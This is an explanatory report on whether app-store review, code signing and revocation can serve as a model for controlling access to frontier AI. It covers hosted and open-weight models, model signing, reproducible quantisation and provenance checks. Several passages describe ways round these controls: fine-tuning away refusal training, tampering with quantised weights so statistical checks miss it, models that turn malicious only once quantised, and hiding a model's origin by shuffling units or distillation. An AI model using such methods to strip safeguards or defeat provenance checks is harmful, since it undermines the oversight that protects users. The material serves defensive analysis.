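# App-store review, code signing and revocation as a model for controlling access to frontier AI

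## How programs and AI models reach the people who run them

Phone and computer makers use app-store review, code signing and revocation to control much of the software that people run. Review is an inspection before release. Code signing attaches a cryptographic signature to a program, showing which key was used to approve the program and that it has not changed since. Revocation cancels an approval after release so that devices stop running the program.

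Frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at a given time, raise a similar control problem. A model that helps a company find security flaws in its own network can also help an intruder find them. Governments and AI developers have to decide what to check before releasing such a model and how to withdraw it afterwards. Phone makers already have working methods for doing both with apps. How far those methods apply to AI models depends largely on how each kind of product reaches the person who runs it.

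### An app's route to a phone

The route relies partly on cryptographic hashes. A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length string that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify a file of any size, much like a fingerprint.

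A public-key signature ties that fingerprint to a publisher. The publisher holds two mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key, and gives out only the public one. To sign a program, the publisher calculates its hash and transforms it with the private key. The public key lets anyone check that the signature matches the file, but not create such a signature. According to *digital signature*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, the method gives evidence of where the data came from and that it is intact, and prevents the signer from later denying the signature. It does not keep the data secret.

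A public key is only a number, though, so an impostor could publish one under somebody else's name. To guard against this, a trusted party, which NIST calls a certification authority, signs a certificate stating that a given key belongs to a given owner. For iPhone apps, that authority is Apple.

To publish an iPhone app, a developer first opens an account. According to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*, the company verifies the real-world identity of each person or business before it issues a certificate. The developer then signs the app and submits it. Apple reviews it to check that it generally works as described and has no obvious bugs or other notable problems, and adds it to the store if it passes. Finally, the phone's kernel, the core of its operating system, runs only code signed with an Apple-issued certificate. This also makes it hard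 for an approved app to load unsigned code later or rewrite itself.

Apple routinely removes apps after approving them. *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that in 2025 Apple turned down more than 138,000 developer enrolments and closed 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns. It reviewed 9.1 million submissions and rejected over 2 million. It also removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as, for instance, a puzzle or a calculator, and had then changed in order to defraud people. The totals deserve some caution because Apple has a commercial interest in showing that its store needs a gatekeeper.

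The Mac has a looser version of the same system. Developers may distribute apps outside the store, but under the default settings they must sign them and have them notarised. According to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*, Apple notarises an app by scanning a copy of its code for known malware and, if it finds none, issuing a ticket that it stores on its servers. When someone first opens a downloaded app, Gatekeeper checks the signature and notarisation, and checks online whether Apple has revoked the developer's certificate. The Mac's owner can override these checks or turn Gatekeeper off entirely, according to Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS*.

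### A frontier model's two routes

Developers train a frontier model rather than writing it line by line. They feed vast amounts of text and other data to a network of simple calculating units, and adjust the strengths of the connections between the units until the network's output improves. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence prepared with guidance from over 100 experts, this first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The connection strengths are called weights, and after training they are a file of billions or trillions of numbers. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and ordinary inference software can load the file.

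Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller set of examples, that changes a model's weights and therefore its behaviour. It costs far less than building a leading model from scratch, which takes hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues mention that the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned a large model for about $10,000.

Developers use safeguards to try to stop models from helping with dangerous tasks. Some safeguards are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others are separate software, such as filters that screen requests and answers, or monitoring for suspicious patterns of use. The location of a safeguard matters because the two routes to the public deliver different things.

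On the hosted route, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud partner runs, and users log in to an account to send requests and receive answers over the internet. *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from the American company Anthropic, describes this kind of access to the company's most capable generally available model in late 2026. Individuals and organisations use the model through paid accounts. Software developers use it through a programming interface, either from Anthropic directly or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When the safeguards flag a request about cybersecurity or biology, the service often passes it to a less capable model. By default, Anthropic also keeps users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Because users never hold the weights, the company can also withdraw a model. In June 2026 it cut off an earlier version, Fable 5, under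 US export controls, and restored access about two weeks later (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

On the open-weight route, the developer publishes the model file itself. In *Qwen3.6-27B* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison describes a typical example from April 2026. The Chinese company Alibaba had put a new model with 27 billion weights on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models for download. The file was 55.6 gigabytes, or about two bytes per weight. Willison instead used a 16.8-gigabyte copy from a third party, Unsloth, which had quantised the model, meaning it stored each weight at lower numerical precision, roughly five bits. A free program called llama.cpp downloaded the copy and ran it on Willison's own computer. Four months later Alibaba released a successor under a permissive licence, and Willison was soon running it on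 two machines (*Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, 2026).

No one had to approve the user or the copy at any point in that chain. The copy also came without the filters and monitoring that surround a hosted model, since they are not part of the weights. The model's training to refuse does come with the file, but Bengio and colleagues report that people who hold the weights can undo it by fine-tuning.

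### Three conditions for gatekeeping

Software gatekeeping works when most users get their software through one channel, the gatekeeper can identify each item exactly, and the user's device blocks anything unapproved. Devices differ in how fully they meet these conditions.

App review depends on a distribution channel that software passes through. Apple reports more than 850 million visitors to its App Store each week. A channel can work without being compulsory. Google lets Android users install software from outside its own store, known as sideloading, and permits rival stores. Yet the UK's competition regulator, the CMA (2025), heard that friction and warning screens discourage people from sideloading. The CMA raised this as a competition concern, but it helps a gatekeeper, because a modest amount of inconvenience keeps most people in the official store.

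Hashes and signatures identify programs exactly. The Eclectic Light Company's *Launching apps in Sonoma 14.6.1* (2024) reproduces the log of a Mac on which someone opened known malware. The system looked up the hashes of the app's code in Apple's database, found that Apple had revoked one of them, and raised a security exception. The hash was only 20 bytes long, but that was enough to distinguish the program from all others. However, a slightly altered copy has a different hash and no longer matches the database entry.

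How much altered copies matter depends on what a machine does with files it does not recognise. An iPhone refuses to run them by default, so altering a banned app does not help an attacker without a new, valid signature. Apple says that in a single month it blocked 2.9 million attempts to install or launch apps distributed illicitly outside its store and the other marketplaces it has approved. A Mac falls between refusing unrecognised files and running them freely, because its checks protect owners who want protection but can be bypassed by those who do not.

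Hosting a model meets all three conditions, at least for the model itself. Every request must pass through the operator's servers, the operator knows exactly which weights it has loaded, and the servers can refuse an account or a request. Requests are the weak point because a dangerous question has no hash to look up, so filters have to judge it by its content, and they make mistakes. Anthropic, for example, has already had to rework the biology safeguards on Fable 5 to reduce false alarms.

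Open-weight models are much harder to control this way. Model-sharing platforms are only a partial distribution channel. Bengio and colleagues think that removing a model from them significantly hinders many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still find copies elsewhere. The quantised copy that Willison ran has a different hash from the original file, as does every fine-tuned version, and an ordinary computer will load any of them. Publishers can sign weights just as they sign programs, but a signature blocks nothing unless the machine that loads the file is set to require one.

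### Four aims that "control" can mean

Proposals to control AI models often leave unclear what the control is for. The purpose could be to block tampered files, block harmful products, choose who receives a product, or stop its use after release. These goals require different tools, and achieving one may not help with the others.

On the Mac, Apple treats signing, which guards against tampering, and notarisation, which screens for harm, as independent steps that different people can carry out. A valid signature proves that the software is what the developer built, but it is no evidence that the developer is honest. Notarisation shows only that Apple had a copy and found no malware it already knew of. If AI models were signed in the same way, a perfect copy of a dangerous model would pass every signature check.

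Public app stores do little to choose recipients, and nearly anyone with the right device can have nearly any app. Recipients are restricted mainly in special cases, such as the apps that Apple lets eligible businesses write for their own staff, which run only on devices the business has authorised. Choosing recipients is central with frontier models, because the same ability can be useful to one person and dangerous when another has it. Anthropic runs verification programmes through which security teams and life-science researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards that allow help ordinary customers do not get.

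Apple arranges its malware defences on the Mac in layers, the last of which is meant to clean up after malicious software that has already run. The operator of a hosted model can stop its use after release by no longer serving it. Bengio and colleagues see no way to roll back all the copies of open weights once the file is public.

### Reading a program and reading a model

The comparison is hardest to make for harmful products. A program consists of instructions, so a reviewer who has the code can work out what it does and under what circumstances. When reading the code is too slow or difficult, the operating system can confine the program instead. On the Mac, apps from Apple's store run in a sandbox, which lets them reach other apps' data only through interfaces the operating system provides. A reviewer does not have to understand every line of a calculator app to be confident that it cannot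 read the user's letters. Both methods sometimes fail, as they did with the 59,000 apps that changed after approval, but they give reviewers something definite to check.

No one can tell everything an AI model will do by reading its weights. What it has learned is spread across an enormous number of connections, and Bengio and colleagues write that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Developers therefore cannot give the quantified assurance against specific harmful behaviour that mature safety-critical industries often have to provide. Confining a model to a sandbox is only a partial substitute. It suits AI agents, meaning models that take actions on a computer, because an operator can deny them access to the internet or the file system. It is of little use when the answer itself is dangerous, since a model can give someone workable instructions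 for a biological weapon without leaving its sandbox.

This difficulty affects some of the four aims more than others. Anyone can verify that a weights file is intact without understanding the numbers in it, and an operator can shut down a hosted model without knowing how it works. But deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release requires knowing what it can do, and deciding who should be allowed to have it largely requires this too.

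In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues found in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that frontier models, particularly OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can interpret and even modify a machine-learning model's raw weights when given them as text. Willison reports in *64 posts tagged “qwen”* that he got one of the paper's examples to work with a model on a laptop. But the weights have to fit into a prompt, and a frontier model has billions or trillions of them, so reviewers still learn what such a model does mostly by running it and examining its output.

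## Publisher identity and digital signatures

A digital signature connects a file to a key. Connecting that key to a real person or company is a separate step, which Apple, Microsoft and Google each handle differently.

### Who vouches for the key

Apple checks the developer's identity, issues the certificate and makes the phones that require it. Apple argues that this deters people from writing malicious apps, because every app in its store comes from someone it can identify. The certificate also contains a ten-character code, the Team ID, which limits the software libraries an app can load after installation. A library must be part of the operating system or have the same Team ID as the app, so an app cannot load code that a different publisher signed.

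Windows relies on certificate authorities, mostly independent companies that sell certificates. *Certified Malware*, by Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, describes the system as it stood in 2017. The authority that sells a publisher its certificate may hold a certificate signed by a second authority, and so on up to a root certificate that the computer already trusts. Windows 10 came with 28 of these roots, belonging to 14 authorities. Any authority could issue a certificate in any publisher's name, so an impostor needed to fool only one authority and could choose which one. Nobody kept an official list of the certificates in existence. Windows also let users run unsigned programs, usually after a warning.

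Android long required even less of developers, who had to sign their apps but could create the key themselves without telling anyone who they were. Google is now requiring them to identify themselves through a programme called developer verification, which it presents as a way to stop malicious actors from hiding behind anonymity (Google, 2026).

Google's *Register on Android Developer Console* describes the registration procedure for developers who distribute apps outside Google's store. The developer first proves their identity, then enters the app's package name (its unique identifier on Android) and the hash of the certificate for the signing key. Because the hash of a public certificate is not secret, the developer of an existing app must also prove possession of the private key by inserting a snippet of text from Google into a copy of the app, signing the copy and uploading it. If two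 developers use the same package name, priority goes to the one whose key accounts for more than half of all known installations. The resulting register links a legal identity to a key and the key to an app, but the procedure does not establish what the app does.

Google opened Android developer verification to all developers in March 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that Google began enforcing it on 30 September at participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. A worldwide rollout starts in January 2027 with seven distributors, among them Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, and will extend over several months to every source of apps, including sideloading. Google says the apps registered so far account for over 99% of Android installations. Students and hobbyists can skip the government ID check and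 the fee if they share their apps with no more than 50 devices.

Users will still be able to install unregistered apps, with some effort. According to Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, the phone's owner must turn on a setting in the developer options, unlock the device again and confirm that nobody is pressuring them. The phone then restarts, and the owner must wait 24 hours before allowing such apps, either for seven days or indefinitely. The delay is meant to hinder scammers who coach victims through an installation, because coaching is much harder to keep up for a whole day.

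It is uncertain how much publisher identity checks improve safety. Google's *Android developer verification* justifies the programme with an analysis that found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. But Google also reviews the apps in its store, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of identity checks from that of app review. Research on how criminals get past identity checks on Windows provides better evidence of what the checks achieve alone.

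### Stolen keys and false names

Before 2017, most of what was known about signed malware came from famous cases such as the Stuxnet worm, which included drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras set out to measure the problem more broadly. They started with antivirus reports from 10.9 million computers running Symantec's products, in which about one in 67 flagged files was signed. They removed adware and similar programs, looked up the rest on VirusTotal, which scans files with dozens of antivirus products, and kept only the files that at least 20 products had flagged. This left 325 samples of signed malware.

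In 136 of these the signature was malformed, usually because someone had copied it from another program. A copied signature does not match the file's hash, so it should be worthless. The researchers tested this by adding each of two old signatures to five ransomware samples, making ten new files. Thirty-four antivirus products failed to detect at least one of the ten, although they had detected the same ransomware unsigned. Many products apparently gave files credit for having a signature without properly checking that it was valid.

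The other 189 samples were properly signed, using 111 certificates. To work out how criminals had obtained these certificates, the researchers looked at what else each one had been used to sign. A certificate found on both harmless programs and malware had probably belonged to an honest publisher who lost control of it. One found only on malware had probably been issued to an impostor, and company registers could help show whether the named business existed.

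This method classified 72 of the certificates as compromised. Three more belonged to developers whose machines were infected, so they unknowingly signed malicious code. Certificate authorities had issued 22 to people who had stolen the identity of a real company or person, including a Korean delivery firm, and five to shell companies. Nine remained unclassified. Malware that started on 180 of the infected developer machines reached 93,016 computers.

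Kim and colleagues chose a strict threshold so that they could examine every sample by hand, so their counts are better evidence of how the abuse worked than of how common it was. A threshold of five antivirus products would have given them 1,136 samples. Eight of the publishers they contacted replied. All eight confirmed that the certificates were theirs, but two disputed that the files were malicious. One publisher suspected that its key had leaked because every developer in the company had access to the machines that stored it.

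Criminals could buy a certificate instead of stealing one. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Gates and colleagues, 2018) investigated four leading sellers in an underground market for Windows certificates.

Code-signing abuse has continued since the early studies. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, collected 3,216,113 signed malicious Windows files, most of them signed after 2017. They counted 43,286 abused certificates, including ones that Windows would not accept. Of these, 11,797 came from publicly trusted authorities and had been used to sign outright malware. The authorities had revoked only 17.56% of that group. The researchers could not establish how most of the certificates came to be abused, because they relied mainly on the reasons authorities published when revoking them.

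Zhao and colleagues found that many abusers obtain several certificates under slightly different names, sometimes from different authorities, so that losing one leaves the others working. Some names are designed to mislead readers, such as "AppIe" with a capital i in place of the l. They found 3,484 groups of certificates that seemed to have a common holder.

A model-sharing platform that required verified publishers would face the same attacks. Verification would make casual impersonation harder and give investigators a name to start from. It would not protect users from a tampered model signed with a key stolen from a reputable laboratory, and they might trust such a model more because of the signature.

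### Signing a model

A published model is usually a folder of files. It contains the weights, which may be split over several files, along with a configuration and a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the units the model processes. An attacker could do harm by altering any of these files. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, therefore released a format that covers the whole folder with one signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format.

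The publisher's software calculates a hash of every file, writes the names and hashes into a list called the manifest, and signs the manifest with the publisher's private key. It saves the result in a small separate file and leaves the model unchanged. To verify a downloaded model, the user's software checks the signature on the manifest with the publisher's public key, hashes each file again and compares the results with the list. If even one number in a weights file has changed, that file's hash no longer matches and the check fails. An attacker cannot change the manifest to match, because that would invalidate the signature.

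Hashing a large model takes time. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report that it took up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, an old model with 1.6 billion weights. At the same rate, a model with 70 billion weights would take about 19 minutes. That delay is tolerable once after a download but awkward every time the model starts. Gan and Ghodsi made hashing up to 269 times faster than their CPU baseline by running it on GPUs.

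The format works with certificates from an authority, keys that publishers generate themselves, and Sigstore, a free signing service. In Sigstore's "keyless" method, the signer logs in through an existing account, such as one with Google or GitHub. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account and expires within minutes. The signer's software signs the manifest and discards the key, and a public log records the event. This removes the weakness behind most of the thefts that Kim, Kwon and Dumitras found, because publishers no longer have to store a key for years. However, it moves the risk to the account, which a thief can also take over.

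Keyless signing establishes less about a publisher than Apple's enrolment does. It identifies the account that signed the model, which may not be traceable to a person. Users also have to know which account to expect and give its name to the verification program, because they learn almost nothing from a valid signature by an account they don't recognize.

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. A customer downloads the model and its signature, fetches NVIDIA's public certificate and runs an open-source program to check the signature. One signed item in the catalogue is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. A valid signature shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published. To be sure that they also match what Meta released, a customer has to trust NVIDIA or compare them with Meta's own files.

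### The quantised copy

Many people who run a model at home use a lower-precision copy instead of the files its developer signed. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, which is far more than the memory of an ordinary computer. At four bits per weight it takes up about 35 gigabytes, and a well-equipped home machine can run it.

Four-bit quantisation shrinks the model to about 35 gigabytes by storing its weights in small blocks. Each block has a scale, and each weight is stored as a small whole number to multiply by that scale. If the scale is 0.02, a weight of 0.073 is stored as 4, and the model later uses 0.08 instead. The scales also take up space, so real four-bit files are slightly larger than 35 gigabytes. The quantised model usually behaves much like the original, but almost every byte of the file is different, so the developer's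 signature cannot confirm anything about the new file.

The person who made the small copy could sign it, which would show who made it but not whether it is a faithful conversion of the signed original. A dishonest quantiser can sign a sabotaged file just as easily. The direct way to check is to repeat the conversion and see whether the same bytes come out. Makers of ordinary software have largely made this kind of check possible. Volunteers can rebuild over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, and get identical files.

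In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) measured how far quantised models are from that standard. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face collections of models in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp reads. Two contained no usable model file, and in the other 198 no publisher had recorded everything needed to reproduce the conversion. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, but the record of the software environment was always missing. GGUF has no field for it, and only 19 of the accompanying descriptions named the version of llama.cpp used.

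The score of 0 out of 198 does not mean the files were impossible to reproduce. Liu and Tsai later attempted the conversion for eight files from four collections of Alibaba's Qwen models, and reproduced one using only the published information. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of the eight came out identical on a standard PC processor, and five on the Arm type found in recent Macs.

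One of those settings is the recipe, which sets the precision of each part of the model. A label such as "4-bit" describes the file as a whole, but publishers keep some parts at higher precision and do not always list which. The other setting is how the processor rounds. To calculate *a* × *b* + *c*, it can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or only once, at the end. The two results sometimes differ in the last digit. When the quantiser is choosing between two almost equally good scales for a block, that difference can change which one it picks, and therefore which numbers it stores.

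A single compiler option makes the tested machines produce identical results. With it, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, went from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. llama.cpp had not made the option its default by September 2026. Some publishers also use calibration data, which are statistics for deciding which weights deserve the most accurate rounding. Liu and Tsai could not recompute these statistics exactly even from the same text, so publishers would have to supply the originals.

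Because honest conversions of a model differ slightly, a tampered conversion can pass as an honest one. Liu and Tsai looked for statistical signs that distinguish tampering from harmless rounding differences. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, someone could scatter about two million small changes without exceeding the variation that a checker would have to tolerate. Far fewer changes can alter the model's output if they are well placed. By slightly changing only the numbers that represent one word, the researchers got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change. The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

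They therefore recommend exact reproduction over statistical detection. The person who quantises a model would sign a manifest of the inputs: the original weights, recipe, calibration statistics and software settings. Independent volunteers would repeat the conversion and post the results in a public log that nobody can edit without detection. Ordinary users could then check the log without needing the 140-gigabyte original. All the parts exist, but publishers would have to start disclosing details they now leave out.

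### Recognising a modified model

Fine-tuning makes a copy harder to link to the original than quantisation does, because quantisation follows a fixed procedure, while fine-tuning depends on training data that the new publisher may keep private. Merging, which combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them, also produces a file that a blocklist of hashes would miss. Hugging Face lets publishers name the model theirs is based on, but a publisher who wants to hide this can leave the field blank or enter false information.

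The weights themselves are harder to disguise, because most modifications are small. An investigator can line up the weights of a suspect model with those of a known one and calculate the correlation, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. If the modification added random changes whose typical size is a fraction *r* of the spread of the original weights, the correlation is 1/√(1 + *r*²). Liu and Tsai found that one step between neighbouring four-bit values is typically about 0.27 of that spread. Rounding to the nearest step then gives an *r* of roughly 0.08 and a correlation of about 0.997. Light fine-tuning should leave the correlation even higher. Two models trained separately from different random starting points should have a correlation close to zero, and in a block of 16 million weights chance alone would rarely move it by even a thousandth.

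Comparing many models in this way produces a family tree that groups closely related models together. The method should work well on ordinary uploads to a model-sharing platform, where most people who modify a model are not trying to hide it. However, correlation is the same in both directions, so investigators need upload dates or other clues to determine which of two models was derived from the other.

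Someone who wants to conceal a model's origin can shuffle the units in a layer of the network and rearrange the connections to the next layer to match. Because the units have no natural order, the model behaves identically, but its weights no longer line up with the original's. An investigator can match up the units before comparing the weights, which works against simple shuffling but becomes harder as the disguises get more elaborate. The most thorough option is distillation, in which a new model learns from the original's answers. The new model may inherit much of the original's ability without sharing any of its weights, so comparing weights would not reveal its origin.

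Developers can also plant a watermark in a model before release. One method trains the model to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt. Anyone who knows the prompt can then use it to test a suspect model, even one that runs on someone else's server and whose weights they can't access. The mark can survive quantisation and modest fine-tuning, though heavier retraining or merging may weaken or erase it. A thief can also add a second mark and claim to be the real owner, so developers need dated evidence that theirs came first. Another kind of watermark subtly biases the model's choice of words. It is usually part of the software that runs the model, so people who have downloaded the weights can leave it out.

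These techniques can give good evidence that one model descends from another, especially when nobody has tried to hide it, but they are less certain than a hash. A platform that used them to block models would have to decide how much resemblance justifies a block, and would sometimes be wrong.

### A valid signature on a harmful model

Even a complete chain of signatures and reproducible conversions would not stop one kind of attack. Liu and Tsai describe earlier research in which the publisher prepares a model that behaves well at full precision but behaves maliciously once someone quantises it. The publisher signs the original, a third party converts it honestly, and volunteers who repeat the conversion get exactly the same file. Every check succeeds, but the user still ends up with a harmful model. It is less clear how easily an attacker could do this in practice, since Liu and Tsai tried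 the published attack code on a small model and did not get it to work.

A digital signature proves who signed a model and that the model has not been altered since, but it does not prove that the model behaves safely. Checking its behaviour requires testing, which must include the quantised version that people will run.

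## How apps are reviewed before release

Apple reviews every new app and update before the App Store offers it to the public, to find out what it does and not just who signed it. Software distributed to Macs and iPhones outside the App Store goes through a narrower check.

### From submission to decision

A developer submits an app through App Store Connect, Apple's website for developers, with a description, screenshots and an age rating. In its *App Review* guide, Apple asks developers for whatever a reviewer needs to see the whole app working. If users have to sign in, the developer supplies a demonstration account. If the app works with unusual hardware, Apple may ask for a video or the hardware itself. An app that uses sensitive data must contain a "purpose string", a short explanation to users of why it needs the data.

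Each submission gets an automated and a human review. According to Apple's *About App Store security*, the automated review scans for known malware. Human reviewers check that the marketing text and screenshots are accurate, because malware is often disguised as a popular app or advertised with features it does not have. They also look for apps that request sensitive data they don't need, and they examine children's apps more strictly.

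Reviewers follow rules that are partly precise and partly open-ended. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) states that Apple will reject anything it considers "over the line", but does not define exactly where the line is. This lets reviewers reject a harmful app that no specific rule covers, but it also makes their decisions harder to predict, which is one reason developers dispute Apple's power to make them.

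When Apple rejects a submission, it tells the developer which guideline the app broke. The developer can discuss the problem with the reviewers, fix it and resubmit, or appeal to the App Review Board. If a reviewer finds a fault in an update that fixes bugs, the developer can usually wait until the next version to correct it, unless it raises a legal or safety concern.

Apple reviews 90% of submissions in less than 24 hours. It does not publish how long a person spends on each one, but its *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), a filing under the EU's Digital Services Act, counts 596 people who moderate content for the store. If they had handled all of that year's 9.1 million submissions, each would have handled about 42 a day, every day of the year. The true figure could be higher or lower, since the 596 include people who moderate advertisements and user ratings, and the filing may leave out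 some reviewers.

Apple also keeps checking apps after it approves them. Automated tools look for malware and for apps whose functions have changed, and scan users' reviews for complaints that suggest a problem. The tools pass suspicious apps to human reviewers, who decide whether to remove them.

### Notarisation on Macs and iPhones

A Mac app distributed outside the store needs only to be notarised and does not go through App Review. According to Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution*, notarisation is an automated scan for malware and signing errors that usually takes less than an hour. Nobody judges whether the app is useful or whether its description is honest. Apple then issues a ticket, which the developer can attach to the app.

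Among other technical conditions, notarisation requires the developer to turn on the "hardened runtime", under which macOS blocks certain risky techniques, such as creating new executable code in memory, unless the app has declared that it needs them. Apple also keeps a record of the software released under each developer's key. A developer who discovers that a thief has been using the key can ask Apple to withdraw the notarisation tickets of the unauthorised versions.

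Notarisation on iPhones is much closer to App Review than the Mac process of the same name. Apple introduced it in 2024 for the European Union, where the law requires the company to let people install apps from other stores and from developers' own websites. The developer selects notarisation as the type of review and sends the app to App Review, which judges it against a subset of the store's guidelines, according to Apple's *Submit for Notarization*. The app must accurately represent its developer, capabilities and costs, according to MacRumors' *This is How Notarization Will Work for iOS Apps* (2024). It must also be free of serious bugs, and Apple checks it for security threats. Apple calls this a baseline for all iPhone apps and confirms that it combines automated checks with human review, in a statement reproduced in *iOS Notarization’s Human Review* (2024).

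A notarised Mac app has passed a malware scan, while a notarised iPhone app has passed a reduced form of store review. Anyone who proposes "notarisation" for AI models would need to say which they mean.

### What Apple's figures count

Apple rejected 2,093,244 of 9,100,620 submissions in 2025, or 23%, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. The rejections consisted of more than 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates. The year before, Apple rejected 1.93 million of about 7.7 million submissions, or 25%, according to AppleInsider's *Millions of apps were denied by Apple in 2024 amid fraud crackdown*. Apple links the growth in submissions to AI tools that help people write apps.

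Most rejections have little to do with malice. The transparency report sorts them by the section of the guidelines that the submission broke:

| Section of the guidelines | Rejections in 2025 | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 1,354,418 | crashes, missing information, inaccurate descriptions |
| Legal | 495,673 | privacy, intellectual property, missing licences |
| Design | 415,532 | copies of other apps, spam, too little function |
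| Business | 283,820 | payment rules, unacceptable business models |
| Safety | 151,159 | objectionable content, risk of physical harm |

The rows add up to more than the total because one submission can break several rules. About 65% of rejected submissions had a performance problem, and only 7% broke a safety rule. The safety figure excludes privacy violations, which can also endanger users, because the guidelines treat privacy as a legal matter. Many rejections are temporary. In 2025 Apple approved 387,087 submissions it had earlier rejected.

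Apple said in May 2026 that it had rejected over 22,000 submissions for containing hidden or undocumented features, and over 371,000 for copying other apps, being spam or otherwise misleading users.

These figures count only what Apple caught. Measuring how well review works would also require the number of harmful apps it missed, which nobody knows. Apple eventually found nearly 59,000 apps that had turned fraudulent after approval, a tactic it calls bait and switch, but all of them had passed review, and some had presumably reached users before Apple found them. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) notes that deceptive apps still get through occasionally.

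Changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. Apple removed 82,509 apps in 2024 and 166,899 in 2025, but 72,271 of the 2025 removals came from a clear-out of outdated apps. A rise in removals could also mean that Apple got better at finding bad apps or that more people submitted them.

PPC Land's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* reports, from a later EU filing, that the apps Apple removed in the first half of 2026 had been downloaded about 260 million times. This gives a hint of how many people use apps that Apple later removes, but it is not a count of victims, because the total may include harmless apps that were merely outdated. Apple does not publish error rates for its automated tools because, it says, people make the final decisions, but human reviewers also make mistakes. A better test would be to submit apps with known faults, or re-examine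 a random sample of approved apps, and publish how many faults the first review missed. Apple's transparency report does not include this measurement.

### Why review cannot be complete

More staff and time would improve app review but could not make it perfect. In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will behave in a particular way, unless all programs behave that way or none do.

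Suppose Apple had a perfect checker that could always tell whether an app will ever send out the user's contacts. Someone could then take any calculation unrelated to contacts and write an app that runs it and sends out the contacts once it finishes. The app would send them only if the calculation finishes, so the checker's answer would also show whether the calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every calculation, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

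Rice's theorem rules out a method that works on every program, but a checker can still be right about a particular app, or about most apps. Apple could also use a checker that rejects every app it cannot prove harmless. Its only mistakes would be rejecting harmless apps, but it would reject a great many of them. To offer about two million apps, a store has to approve some whose behaviour it has not fully established.

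In practice, dishonest developers can evade review with methods simpler than an endless calculation. A reviewer sees how an app behaves on certain devices on a certain day, but the app can be programmed to change its behavior at a later date or on instructions from the developer's server. Many apps also get much of their content from a server, so a developer can change what users see without changing the file that Apple signed.

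### Two kinds of failure

*Jekyll on iOS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2013) showed how a developer could hide harmful behavior from app reviewers. The researchers took an open-source news reader and added a security flaw and fragments of code that were harmless when the app ran normally. Once the app was on a phone, their server could exploit the flaw to make the app run the fragments in a new, harmful order. A reviewer who traced every path through the submitted program would not have found the harmful one, because it did not exist until the server created it. Code signing did not stop the attack either, because the app ran only code that Apple had already signed.

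Apple approved the app after seven days. The researchers downloaded it to their own test devices and immediately withdrew it from the store. Apple's download statistics showed that nobody else had installed it. On iOS 6, then the current version, they could make the app post tweets, record video and read the phone's identity number. On the older iOS 5, it could also send emails and text messages. They reported the method to Apple in March 2013.

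The experiment involved a single app, and iPhone security has changed a great deal since, so it does not show that such attacks are common or that this one would still work. The paper's more lasting conclusion is that Apple could not reliably catch such apps by searching for planted flaws. Attackers can disguise the flaws and make them hard to trigger, and a search thorough enough to have a chance of finding them would slow down review for everyone. Wang and colleagues argued for monitoring apps while they run.

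Mac notarisation failed more simply in August 2020, when Apple notarised malware disguised as an update to Adobe's Flash Player. A Twitter user, Peter Dantini, found it on a website imitating that of Homebrew, a popular tool for programmers. In *Apple Approved Malware*, Wardle (2020) identified it as Shlayer, a widespread family of malware that fills Macs with unwanted advertising software, and believed it was the first malicious code known to have been notarised. Apple revoked its approval on 28 August, but two days later the site was offering a nearly identical version that Apple had notarised under another developer's name. The security company Intego reported in *Apple notarizes dozens of Mac malware samples* that Apple had notarised dozens of related files that month.

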